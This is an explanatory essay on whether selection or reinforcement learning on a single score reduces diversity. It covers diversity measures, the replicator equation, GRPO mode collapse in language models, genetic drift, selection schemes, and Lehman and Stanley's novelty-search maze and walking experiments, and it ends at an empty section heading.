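# Does strong optimization of a single objective destroy diversity?

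## What counts as diversity, and what optimizing one score means

Single-objective optimization is any process that favours candidates that score better on one measure, such as the fitness of a simulated robot or the yield of a wheat variety. Programmers, breeders and ecologists have all seen candidates become more alike during this process. It is less clear how general this pattern is or how much it matters.

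Two cases show why. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, bred neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one arm of the experiment, they scored each network by how close its robot was to the goal when time ran out. One dead end stops just short of the goal, so robots that drive into it score well, and a population bred on that score tends to end up there. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked fifteen language models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river.

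The cases are only partly alike. The robots crowded together because of a known score, and the crowding kept them from the goal. We can't tell from the river answers alone what training did to the models, because people have long compared time to a river. The similarity of those answers also doesn't harm a reader who wanted only one metaphor.

### Populations, policies and separate choosers

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidate solutions. In the maze, each candidate is a small network that converts readings from six distance sensors and a crude compass into steering and thrust. The program scores every candidate with a fitness function and selects parents, favoring high scorers. It then creates new candidates by making small random changes to copies of the parents (mutation) or by mixing two parents (crossover). The new candidates replace older ones, and the loop repeats.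 Selection pressure is how strongly the program favors high scorers. Under weak pressure, the best candidate leaves slightly more offspring than the average one, and under extreme pressure, it is the parent of the entire next generation. Natural selection follows the same loop, with survival and reproduction in place of a computed score.

Reinforcement learning for a language model optimizes a policy rather than a population. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer, and it is more diverse when it spreads those probabilities more widely. Training repeatedly samples some answers, rewards them, and updates the model so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by checking the number at the end of a maths solution.

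GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) drew sixteen answers per question in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Suppose four of the sixteen are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the words of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all sixteen are right, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

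Under this arithmetic, four copies of one correct solution score the same as four different correct solutions. The original GRPO objective has one term that restrains the policy, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy π moves away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this round of training. The penalty is based on the sum, over possible answers y, of π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It protects the reference policy's spread of answers, whether wide or narrow. Jin and colleagues left out the penalty, which was also absent from an earlier variant of the algorithm.

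Diversity can also shrink without any breeding or training. If every farmer in a region plants the top variety in the same yield table, each has made a sensible choice, but the result is a monoculture, in which many users rely on one variety. Selection pressure here is how closely people follow the ranking. Something similar can happen in software, where many people may now use the same AI tool for the same job. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examines 73 websites made by "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it.

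### Counting types

Ecologists usually split diversity into variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly individuals are spread across the types) and disparity (how different the types are from each other). *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (Van Dam, 2019) treats an increase in any one of these as an increase in diversity. This is reasonable, but two people measuring different components can then report opposite trends in the same collection and both be right.

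The most common measure, entropy, reflects both variety and balance. If type i has share p_i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one type has everything. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number of types, meaning the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. The table shows this calculation for four crop varieties on one farm, along with a second effective number, 1/Σp_i², which gives more weight to the common types.

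| Shares of the four varieties | Entropy H | exp(H) | 1/Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A plain count would read four, four, four, one, and would miss nearly the whole decline.

We take the exponential because entropy itself does not scale with the number of types. Gaggiotti, Chao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Diversity from genes to ecosystems* that entropy and related indices instead measure uncertainty about the next individual drawn. Heterozygosity, the index geneticists favour, is the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ (1 − Σp²). With a hundred equally common variants, it is 0.99. If half of them disappear, it falls only to 0.98, while the effective number falls from 100 to 50.

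For a language model, entropy can be measured over tokens or over final answers, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines both. Token-level entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over all positions in the text. Answer-level entropy depends only on how often the model gives each final answer. A model that always arrives at 42, but in fifty different wordings, has plenty of token-level entropy and an answer-level entropy of zero.

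When researchers write that a model's entropy falls during training, they usually mean its token-level entropy. This measures variety in wording fairly well. Across four training set-ups, Jin and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of unrepeated word sequences in the answers. But token entropy is a poor measure of useful variety. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that a model can keep it high by choosing at random among words that look plausible locally but lead to invalid reasoning. Measuring entropy over whole answers does not help much, because invalid answers vastly outnumber valid ones and most of any extra spread will fall on them.

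### Distances, coverage and repeated attempts

An effective number based only on shares treats all types as equally different, so ten nearly identical strains of wheat count for as much as ten unrelated crops. Pairwise distance measures disparity, or how different the items are. For texts, researchers usually use a model to convert each text into a vector of numbers (an embedding), with similar meanings close together, then average the distance over all pairs. *The Vendi Score* (2022) combines both ideas in an effective number that accounts for similarity, so a sample with a score of m is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items.

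But averages over pairs lose information. Van Dam gives the example of three industries that each employ three occupations. In one version all three industries share one occupation, and in another each pair of industries shares a different occupation. Every pairwise similarity is the same in both versions, but the first has seven occupations in total and the second has six. Van Dam's measure, which accounts for overlap across the whole set, gives effective numbers of 2.08 for the first and 1.89 for the second.

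A larger test had similar results. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built series of datasets in which only one component of diversity changed (variety, balance or disparity), and ran 21 measures on them. None of the measures responded to only one component. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did well on artificial data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the true ordering fell to about half. How badly it did also depended on the embedding model.

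Roboticists more often care about what a candidate does than what it is made of. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, separate the fitness value, which records how well a candidate solves the problem, from a behaviour descriptor, which records how it does so. Coverage is the share of possible behaviours that the search has found, measured by dividing the descriptor space into cells and reporting the percentage filled. If the space has too many dimensions for a grid, the mean distance from each candidate to its nearest neighbours can be used instead. If the descriptor in the maze is the robot's final position and the grid has a hundred cells, a population stuck in one dead end might cover 1% of them. Coverage does not measure quality, so a robot that ends up somewhere useless fills a cell as well as any other.

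Pass@k, by contrast, measures only success. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question on which the model succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other averages 50% at both one attempt and eight. A model that solves each problem a quarter of the time averages 25% at one attempt and 90% at eight. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k gives some idea of how much a model gains from trying again. But a model can score very well on pass@k with only one method per problem.

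### Where the measures part company

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of that last possibility. After GRPO training, a small language model's pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. But on a separate set of problems, chosen because each can be solved in several ways, the average number of distinct approaches among sixteen correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Another language model sorted the solutions by approach. It agreed with human labels 85% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators agreed with each other.

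Lee and colleagues also show how measures of wording can give misleading results. In one of their examples, two solutions both use the discriminant of a quadratic and differ only in their algebra, while a third uses a different mechanism but similar notation. Standard measures of word overlap and embedding distance rate the two discriminant solutions as further apart than the pair with different mechanisms. Even rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 was enough to make solutions with the same approach score as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

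In evolutionary search, too, diversity depends on what you measure. Lehman and Stanley note that if a maze robot's final position defines its behaviour, then the many networks that bring it to the same spot all count as one behaviour. A population stuck in a dead end could therefore have very different networks but show little variety in behaviour.

How diverse the metaphors about time appear depends on the measure. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, "time" was the least diverse by average similarity among one model's answers. On two other measures, which count how many directions the answers spread in, it was the second most diverse and the most diverse. The answers cluster tightly around the river metaphor, but the little variation that remains is spread across many directions. The effective number of metaphors is 6.23 if every comparison counts, including those from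 answers that offered several, and 1.86 among answers that committed to one. Readers could still mistake 1.86 for two types of similar size, when the river actually had 85.1%. It seems wise to read any effective number alongside the share of the largest type.

Different measures can give different amounts of diversity for the same set. *One Tool, One Taste?* estimates the effective number of designs among its 73 websites as 12.0 on a similarity-based measure, and as 8.0 or 6.0 after sorting the sites into groups, depending on how much weight the common groups get. All three are far below 73, but without a comparable set of sites from before the tool existed, they don't show a decline in diversity.

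### Within one system and between systems

Ecologists who sample a forest in plots distinguish the average diversity within a plot, the diversity between plots, and the total for the forest. When these are measured as effective numbers, the total equals the within-plot diversity multiplied by the between-plot diversity. Suppose ten farms each grow one variety, and all ten varieties differ. The effective number is 1 within a farm, 10 between farms, and 10 in total. If each farm instead grows the same ten varieties in equal parts, the effective number is 10 within a farm and 1 between farms, and the total is still 10. A disease specific to one variety would destroy one farm's entire crop in the first case and a tenth of every farm's crop in the second.

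*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. It uses "intra-model repetition" for one model that keeps producing similar answers and "inter-model homogeneity" for different models that produce similar answers to each other. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute much of that paper's evidence, though they agree that answers are concentrated. The distinction is sound but easy to overlook. An experiment that trains one model can show only a loss of variety within that model. If fifteen models each relied on a single metaphor, each would seem very repetitive to its own users, but together they could still supply fifteen metaphors.

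### Fall, harm and recovery

Understanding how optimization affects diversity requires answering three separate questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Showing that diversity fell requires applying the same measure before and after optimization, or to both the optimized result and something nobody optimized. Low diversity alone is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that there is no matching collection of human answers for the metaphors, so the dominance of the river metaphor could be a collapse in diversity or an accurate reflection of how people write.

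To tell whether a fall in diversity does harm, we have to measure some other outcome, and the link between the two can be loose. Jin and colleagues trained one model with plain GRPO and another with a bonus that kept its entropy up. Entropy ended at 0.018 in the first and 0.309 in the second, about seventeen times higher, but average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 45.0% and 45.4%. The gain in accuracy from training therefore didn't require the loss of entropy, but the loss barely reduced accuracy either.

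Whether the loss can be undone depends on whether the missing types are rare or gone. A language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and other metaphors for time still turn up occasionally, so a different prompt may make them more common. A gene variant that has vanished from a closed population comes back only if the same mutation happens again. The usual measures of diversity barely change when a rare type disappears. In the table of crop varieties, the effective number falls only from 1.18 to 1.00 between the last two rows, even though the farmer loses the seed of three varieties.

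## How selection by a single score removes variants

Suppose a farmer plants equal areas of four crop varieties, which yield 8, 7, 7 and 6 tonnes per hectare, and wants the highest average yield. Replacing a hectare of the worst variety with the best adds 2 tonnes, and replacing a hectare of either middle variety adds 1. These gains don't shrink as the best variety spreads, so the farmer gets the highest average by planting only the best variety.

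The same is true of any average of fixed scores. If type i has share p_i and score f_i, the average score is F = Σ p_i f_i, which is linear in the shares, so no mixture can score higher than the best single type. Variety in itself neither raises nor lowers F, so maximizing F removes it whenever keeping it would lower the average at all. If two types tie for best, every mixture of those two scores equally well, and we can't predict which mixture to expect from maximizing F alone.

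We now know where the highest average is, but not whether a population or a policy reaches it, how long that takes, or what happens to diversity on the way. To answer those questions, we need a rule for how the shares change.

### The replicator equation

Suppose each type multiplies at its own rate f_i, its fitness. Its share of the population then grows only if it multiplies faster than the average:

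dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − F)

This is the replicator equation. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives it by letting the number of each type grow at rate f_i and dividing by the total. The easiest way to solve it is to compare two types. The average F cancels, which leaves d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = f_i − f_j. If the fitnesses are constant, the log of the ratio changes at a constant rate, and because the shares must add up to one,

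p_i(t) = p_i(0) exp(f_i t) / Σ_j p_j(0) exp(f_j t)

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, apply this formula to evolutionary search, where t also measures how strong the selection has been. As t grows, the fittest type's share approaches one, and a small lead only delays this. With a lead of 0.1 per unit time, the ratio between the best type and its rival grows by a factor of 2.7 every 10 units, while with a lead of 0.001 this takes 1,000 units.

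In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated that fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance, and called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Baez shows what is right about it. Average fitness can change because the shares change or because the fitnesses themselves do:

dF/dt = Σ f_i dp_i/dt + Σ p_i df_i/dt

The first sum always equals Var(f), the variance in fitness across the population. The second is zero in special cases, such as when every type's fitness is constant. In that case average fitness never falls. It rises as long as the population contains types with different fitness, and selection removes those differences as the average rises.

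If fitnesses aren't constant, selection can lower average fitness. Suppose cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 3x + 1, where x is the share of cooperators. Defectors always earn more, so they spread. But average earnings are 1 + 2x, which falls from 3 to 1 as the cooperators die out. The variance in earnings is positive throughout, and the shift toward the higher-earning type raises the average, but the resulting fall in both types' earnings lowers it three times as much. In Baez's general version of the theorem, the variance is the squared speed at which the shares change, on a scale that gives extra weight to changes in rare types, so differences in fitness guarantee that the shares change but not that average fitness rises.

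### Diversity can rise before it falls

To see what selection does to entropy, we differentiate H = −Σ p_i ln p_i and substitute the replicator equation. The shares always sum to one, so one term drops out, leaving

dH/dt = −Σ p_i (f_i − F) ln p_i = −Cov(f, ln p)

Entropy falls while the fitter types tend to be common and rises while they tend to be rare. If all types start out equally common, the fitter ones immediately become more common than the rest, so the covariance is t × Var(f) and entropy falls from the beginning. But new and better types usually start out rare, so entropy can rise at first.

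In one example, three types have shares of 1%, 49.5% and 49.5%. The two common types are equally fit, and the rare one has a fitness advantage of 0.1 per unit time.

| Time | Share of the best type | Effective number of types | Rise in average fitness per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.10 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 6.9% | 2.45 | 0.0006 |
| 39 | 33.3% | 3.00 | 0.0022 |
| 46 | 50.1% | 2.83 | 0.0025 |
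| 57 | 75.1% | 2.08 | 0.0019 |
| 92 | 99.0% | 1.06 | 0.0001 |

Diversity rises for the first 39 units of time, until the three types are equally common. It then falls, returning to its starting value at about t = 57, when the best type already makes up three quarters of the population. Measuring diversity only at the start and at t = 57 would therefore show almost no change. Improvement is fastest at t = 46, when diversity is falling but still well above its starting value.

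The replicator equation predicts that diversity ends up low if the fitnesses stay constant and one type is best, but diversity doesn't have to fall at every moment. Over a short experiment, it could rise or fall.

### Ties

Under the replicator equation, equally fit types always keep the same ratio to each other. If a population starts with two equally fit, excellent types at 50% and 30% and a poor type at 20%, it ends with the excellent types at 62.5% and 37.5%. The effective number of types is then 1.94, so selection has removed little besides the poor type.

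Training a language model usually means gradient ascent on a policy, which follows a slightly different rule. In the simplest model, each answer has a number z_i, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns logits into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to the effect on average reward. This effect works out as p_i a_i, where a_i is the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales every advantage for a question alike.) Since ln(p_i/p_j) is just z_i − z_j,

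d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

This is Theorem 3.1 of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). The replicator equation would give a_i − a_j. The extra factors of p come from sampling, because a common answer is sampled more often and so contributes more to the update.

These factors can favour a common answer over a better one. Suppose three answers earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and have probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35%. The average reward is 0.59, so the advantages of the first two are 0.41 and 0.31. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become about 0.02 and 0.19. The second-best answer's lead over the best one therefore grows, at least for a while. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best answers still win in the long run under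 exact gradient ascent.

Now give two answers a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. The average reward is 1 − p_3, so each right answer has an advantage of p_3, and the theorem becomes

d/dt ln(p_1/p_2) = p_3 (p_1 − p_2)

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if one of two right answers is more likely, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps rising as long as the wrong answer has any probability. The rise slows as the wrong answer disappears, so it isn't obvious whether the less likely right answer survives. They do not determine the ratio's limit.

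Two quantities stay constant during training, and together they determine how probability is finally divided between the two right answers. The first, which Barzdukas and colleagues use in their proof, is the difference exp(−z_2) − exp(−z_1), where z_1 and z_2 are the right answers' logits. The second is the sum of all the logits, which is constant because the values of p_i a_i always add up to zero. As the wrong answer's logit falls without limit, the sum of the other two must rise without limit. If answer 1 started out likelier, the constant difference puts a ceiling on z_2, so only z_1 can keep rising, and the probability of answer 1 approaches one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves the same for the average behaviour of GRPO with two tied answers and one worse one. If the two right answers start out exactly equal, they stay equal and end at one half each.

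The process is slow, however. Starting again from 50%, 30% and 20%, the right answers reach about 78% and 21% by the time the wrong one falls to 1%, and 93% and 7% by the time it falls to 0.04%. In the long run the smaller share declines in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as much training. Many training runs would probably stop long before the collapse was complete.

Sinha and colleagues claim more than their theorem supports. In their abstract, they say the log-ratio of two outcomes changes linearly with the difference in their rewards, which leads to exponential divergence. That describes the replicator equation, under which outcomes with equal rewards don't diverge. They also call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards, but if all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Two tied answers diverge in probability only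 while a worse answer remains. The theorem also doesn't hold for every entropy bonus or KL penalty the trainer might add, because either one changes the objective.

Their experiments show a tie breaking in practice. In one, an agent crosses a grid to reach either of two equally rewarded endpoints, with 35 paths leading to one and 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO reached both endpoints early in training, but once trained, it ended almost every run at the endpoint with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. Because the rewards were equal, the asymmetry came from the layout of the grid. Something similar could happen when one correct proof has many more possible wordings than another.

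Other analyses disagree about what GRPO does when two solutions score the same. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that GRPO roughly preserves the ratio of two correct solutions. By contrast, STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, lets the more likely one take over, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, evens out the probabilities of the preferred answers. The disagreement seems to come from how each analysis models an update. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, the log-ratio of two solutions changes in proportion to the difference in their scores, as in the replicator equation, while Theorem 3.1 also includes the factors of p. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives both versions. Plain gradient ascent on the logits gives the additional factors, but adding a KL penalty to each small step for moving away from the current policy removes them,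 which gives the replicator equation.

Neither version fully describes a language model, which uses the same parameters to produce every answer to every question. The safest conclusion is that giving every correct answer the same reward doesn't protect the rarer ones. Whether training actively removes them depends on the algorithm.

### Chance

These equations all assume that every type is sampled in exact proportion to its share. A real training run uses only the answers it happens to sample. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tests the effect of this sampling by running GRPO on a small problem with three equally correct tokens. Even when all three started equally likely, one came to dominate. By chance, one token was sampled slightly more often than the others, the update raised its probability, and it was then sampled even more often. The total probability of a correct answer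 stayed high, so the training reward would not have revealed the loss of diversity.

Small samples also make rare answers hard to recover. An answer with a 5% probability is missing from 44% of groups of sixteen samples. If the group contains other right answers and some wrong ones, the other right answers become more likely, but the missing one gets no direct reinforcement.

In a population, random loss of this kind is called genetic drift. If a hundred equally fit individuals produce the next generation through a hundred random draws of a parent, each individual has a chance of (1 − 1/100)^100, or about 37%, of never being a parent. This chance approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as the population grows. In a population of N, two members of the new generation have a 1 in N chance of sharing a parent, so heterozygosity, the chance that two random draws differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each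 generation. It halves in about 69 generations in a population of 100, and in about 6,900 in a population of 10,000.

Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured drift in populations of random 100-bit strings. They switched off mutation and crossover and gave every string the same score, so selection was random and favoured none of them. All the strings became identical after an average of 205 generations in a population of 100, 394 in a population of 200 and 818 in a population of 400.

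This loss comes from how the program draws parents, and a different method can avoid it. In stochastic universal sampling, the program spins a wheel once and selects parents at N evenly spaced pointers, so an individual expected to have one offspring gets exactly one. When Gulayeva and colleagues used this method with equal scores, no population became uniform within 100,000 generations.

Drift can also remove the best type. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that in a standard model of a finite population, a single individual with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of leaving no lasting descendants. The chance of leaving lasting descendants is roughly proportional to the advantage. In the earlier example, the best type had a 1% share, or one individual in a population of 100. With a 10% advantage over the others, it would still die out about nine times in ten. In those cases, diversity would never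 rise to three types, and drift would eventually leave only one of the two inferior types.

### How fast selection works

Programmers can measure selection pressure by its takeover time, the number of generations a single best individual needs to fill all but one place in the population when nothing but selection operates. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), worked this out for several common methods. In tournament selection, the program draws s individuals at random, picks the best as a parent, and repeats until it has enough parents. A parent falls short of the best type only if all s individuals in its tournament do. If Q is the share of the population that falls short, then, it becomes Q^s in the next generation. For a population of n, this gives a takeover time of about

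[ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

Selection by tournaments of two makes a population of 256 uniform in about 10 generations, while random drawing alone took roughly 200 generations to do the same to a population of 100.

Selecting in proportion to score can reduce diversity far more slowly than tournament selection, even when both maximize the same score. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about n ln n generations, or around 1,400 for the same 256 individuals. As the population improves, scores bunch together near the top, and the best individual has hardly any more offspring than the next best. A tournament depends only on rank, so its selection pressure doesn't weaken as the differences in score shrink.

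Blickle and Thiele (1996) used a different measure, "loss of diversity", which is the proportion of individuals in a single generation that selection leaves without offspring. Their formula gives 25% for tournaments of two. In *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* (2002), Motoki found that simulated populations lose a much larger share, and calculated an expected loss of 43.2% for a large population.

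The difference is due to chance. If individuals are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and selected in tournaments of two, an individual at rank x has 2x offspring on average. Blickle and Thiele in effect added up the shortfalls below one offspring, which occur only in the bottom half and come to a quarter of the population. But an individual at rank x has a chance of about exp(−2x) of having no offspring. Averaged over all ranks, this chance is (1 − e^−2)/2, or 43.2%. Even the best individual has no offspring 13.5% of the time, so many programs copy it into the next generation.

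| Tournament size | Loss per generation, Blickle and Thiele | Loss per generation, Motoki | Takeover time for 256 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random drawing) | – | 36.8% | – |
| 2 | 25.0% | 43.2% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 38.5% | 50.4% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 53.5% | 60.6% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 69.7% | 73.3% | 3.2 |

With tournaments of two, random drawing alone would account for 36.8 of the 43.2 percentage points of loss, so selection adds about 6. That small addition builds up quickly because selection pushes in the same direction every generation. Random drawing removes good and bad individuals alike, and lineages become more or less common without any consistent direction.

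"Loss of diversity" is also a misleading name, because the measure counts individuals rather than types. In a population of identical copies, every tournament is a tie, so tournaments of two would leave about 37% of individuals without offspring, as random drawing does, even though the population had no diversity to lose. The measure is useful for comparing selection methods, but it is a poor guide to how much variety a particular population has lost.

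### When the result fails

The argument that one type takes over depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them can let others survive.

This account of selection assumes that scores stay constant. If they change, the log-ratio of two types changes by the accumulated difference between their scores. A type that leads by 0.1 for 20 units of time and then trails by 0.1 for the next 20 returns to its original share. Changing conditions can therefore preserve both types for a long time, but only if neither has a higher score on average. If one does, it still displaces the other, but more slowly. In a small population, a type may also die out while its score is lower, before conditions change in its favor.

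The result also assumes that a type's score doesn't depend on how common it is. Suppose type 1's lead over type 2 is 0.1 × (0.6 − p_1). Type 1 then spreads when it makes up less than 60% of the population and declines when it makes up more, so the mixture settles at 60% and 40%, with an effective number of 1.96. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, which has many natural examples in ecology. Frequency dependence preserves diversity only if a type's relative advantage falls as it spreads. The cooperators and defectors didn't meet this condition, because both earned less when cooperators were rare and the gap between them never changed.

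This result also depends on there being a single environment. If ten farms have different soils and each picks its own best variety, the region may keep ten varieties even though each farm grows only one, because a variety that does well on one farm doesn't displace those on the others. If all the farmers instead choose by average yield across the region, the region is effectively one environment again, and only one variety remains.

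Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model to show what selection in one environment can discard. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles, "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly if the question carried the label A and refused if it carried the label B, and Bob did the reverse. The team then used GRPO to train the model only on questions labelled A, so the reward did not measure Bob's ability to answer B questions. After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same apart from the label. Training on B questions instead selected Bob. The two roles were artificial, and a real model's abilities probably don't separate so neatly.

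The average score must also be the whole objective for selection to remove variants in this way. Adding a KL penalty or dividing the reward by an answer's probability changes the objective, so the optimum can include several types.

Finally, the result assumes little new variation. Selection only changes the shares of types that already exist, while mutation and crossover keep producing others. Suppose the best type mutates at a rate μ into an inferior type that is behind by s. Mutation adds the inferior type as fast as selection removes it when its share is μ/s. With μ = 0.001 and s = 0.1, that share is 1%, so the inferior type never disappears, but the effective number of types is still only 1.06. Preserving much diversity this way takes a lot of mutation or weak selection.

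Otwinowski and LaMont based an algorithm on this balance. After creating each new candidate, the algorithm adjusts the strength of selection to return the population's entropy to a fixed target. They tried targets of 3, 4 and 5, which correspond to effective numbers of about 20, 55 and 148 candidates. When the target was too low, the population could settle before it reached the best solution, while a high target required many more evaluations.

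## Novelty search against objective search

In many searches, the way to the best solution leads through worse ones. Suppose a robot sits in a dead end 20 metres from its goal, and the only open route first takes it back to a point 60 metres away. If we score robots by their final distance from the goal, a robot that gets only as far as that point scores worse than one that stays in the dead end, so selection removes it. A score is deceptive when improving it leads the search away from the best solution. The removed robot is a stepping stone, a candidate that scores poorly but leads to better ones.

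Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. That definition can't explain why a search failed, because a problem counts as deceptive only if the search fails. The narrower sense is more useful, since we can check a maze for deception by looking at its map.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search rewards behaviour unlike what the search has already produced and ignores the goal. The programmer first decides what counts as behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is its final position. Each robot x then gets a novelty score, which is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours μ_1, ..., μ_k:

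ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already explored. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 3 metres away scores 2, and one whose neighbours finished 10, 12 and 14 metres away scores 12. (In the maze, Lehman and Stanley squared the distances.) The most novel robots become parents, and the evolutionary algorithm otherwise runs as usual. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

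This is a form of negative frequency-dependent selection, because the more robots finish in one place, the lower each of them scores. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley argued in 2008 that searching for novelty can solve problems even though there are so many ways to be different, because the easy ways run out. Once a population has found several ways to drive into a wall, a robot has to avoid the walls to do anything new.

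### The mazes

In the 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They ran it with selection by closeness to the goal, by novelty, or at random, and kept all other settings the same. Each run had a population of 250 and could evaluate up to 250,000 robots.

The medium maze has dead ends near the goal, and a robot must weave through a harder passage to do better. Fitness search and novelty search both solved it in all 40 runs, but fitness search needed an average of 56,334 evaluations, while novelty search needed 18,274. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 48,705 for fitness search and 20,447 for novelty search. In the hard maze, the route to the goal passes through areas where the fitness score is much lower. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, fitness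 search in 3, and random selection in 4.

Lehman and Stanley also plotted where every robot finished in typical runs. The end points clustered in the dead ends under fitness search but were spread much more evenly through both mazes under novelty search.

The table includes two more tests, one with part of the outer wall removed and one that rewarded robots for finishing at an unusual distance from the goal.

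| What selection rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, outer wall opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| A novel final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| A novel distance from the goal | – | 11 of 40 | – |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

### Learning to walk

Lehman and Stanley next tried a task that they had not designed to mislead objective search. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only input came from a ground-contact sensor in each foot, so it had no information about its balance or the angles of its joints. Fitness was the squared distance travelled. Novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second, so two robots that reached the same spot by different gaits could count as different.

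Early in the search, the robots fall over. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically may be closer to walking than one that lunges forward, but if it falls sooner, it gets a lower fitness score. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those from fitness search walked 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from fitness search. Rhythmic gaits emerged in 80% of the novelty runs, while more than 40% of the fitness runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps.

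Novelty search's advantage was smaller than in the hard maze, and its results varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for objective search. Still, walking is a standard robotics problem, and distance is the obvious way to score it.

### Too many ways to be different

With two of the hard maze's walls removed, robots could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than fitness search, which solved it in 2. Outside the walls, a robot can reach a new place by driving at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes.

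The number of possible behaviours seems to matter less to novelty search than whether new behaviour is likely to require a useful skill. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which turned its behaviour into a list of 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. When they instead divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical, novelty search took about three times as long but still reliably found the goal.

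*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) is more pessimistic about large behaviour spaces, warning that novelty search can become unfocused in them and spend most of its effort in regions that never lead anywhere promising. Lehman and Stanley themselves expect novelty search to have trouble with tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall or the laws of physics restricts what a candidate can do. They also point out that nothing in novelty search rewards refining a solution once it has been found.

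### Misdirection or lost diversity?

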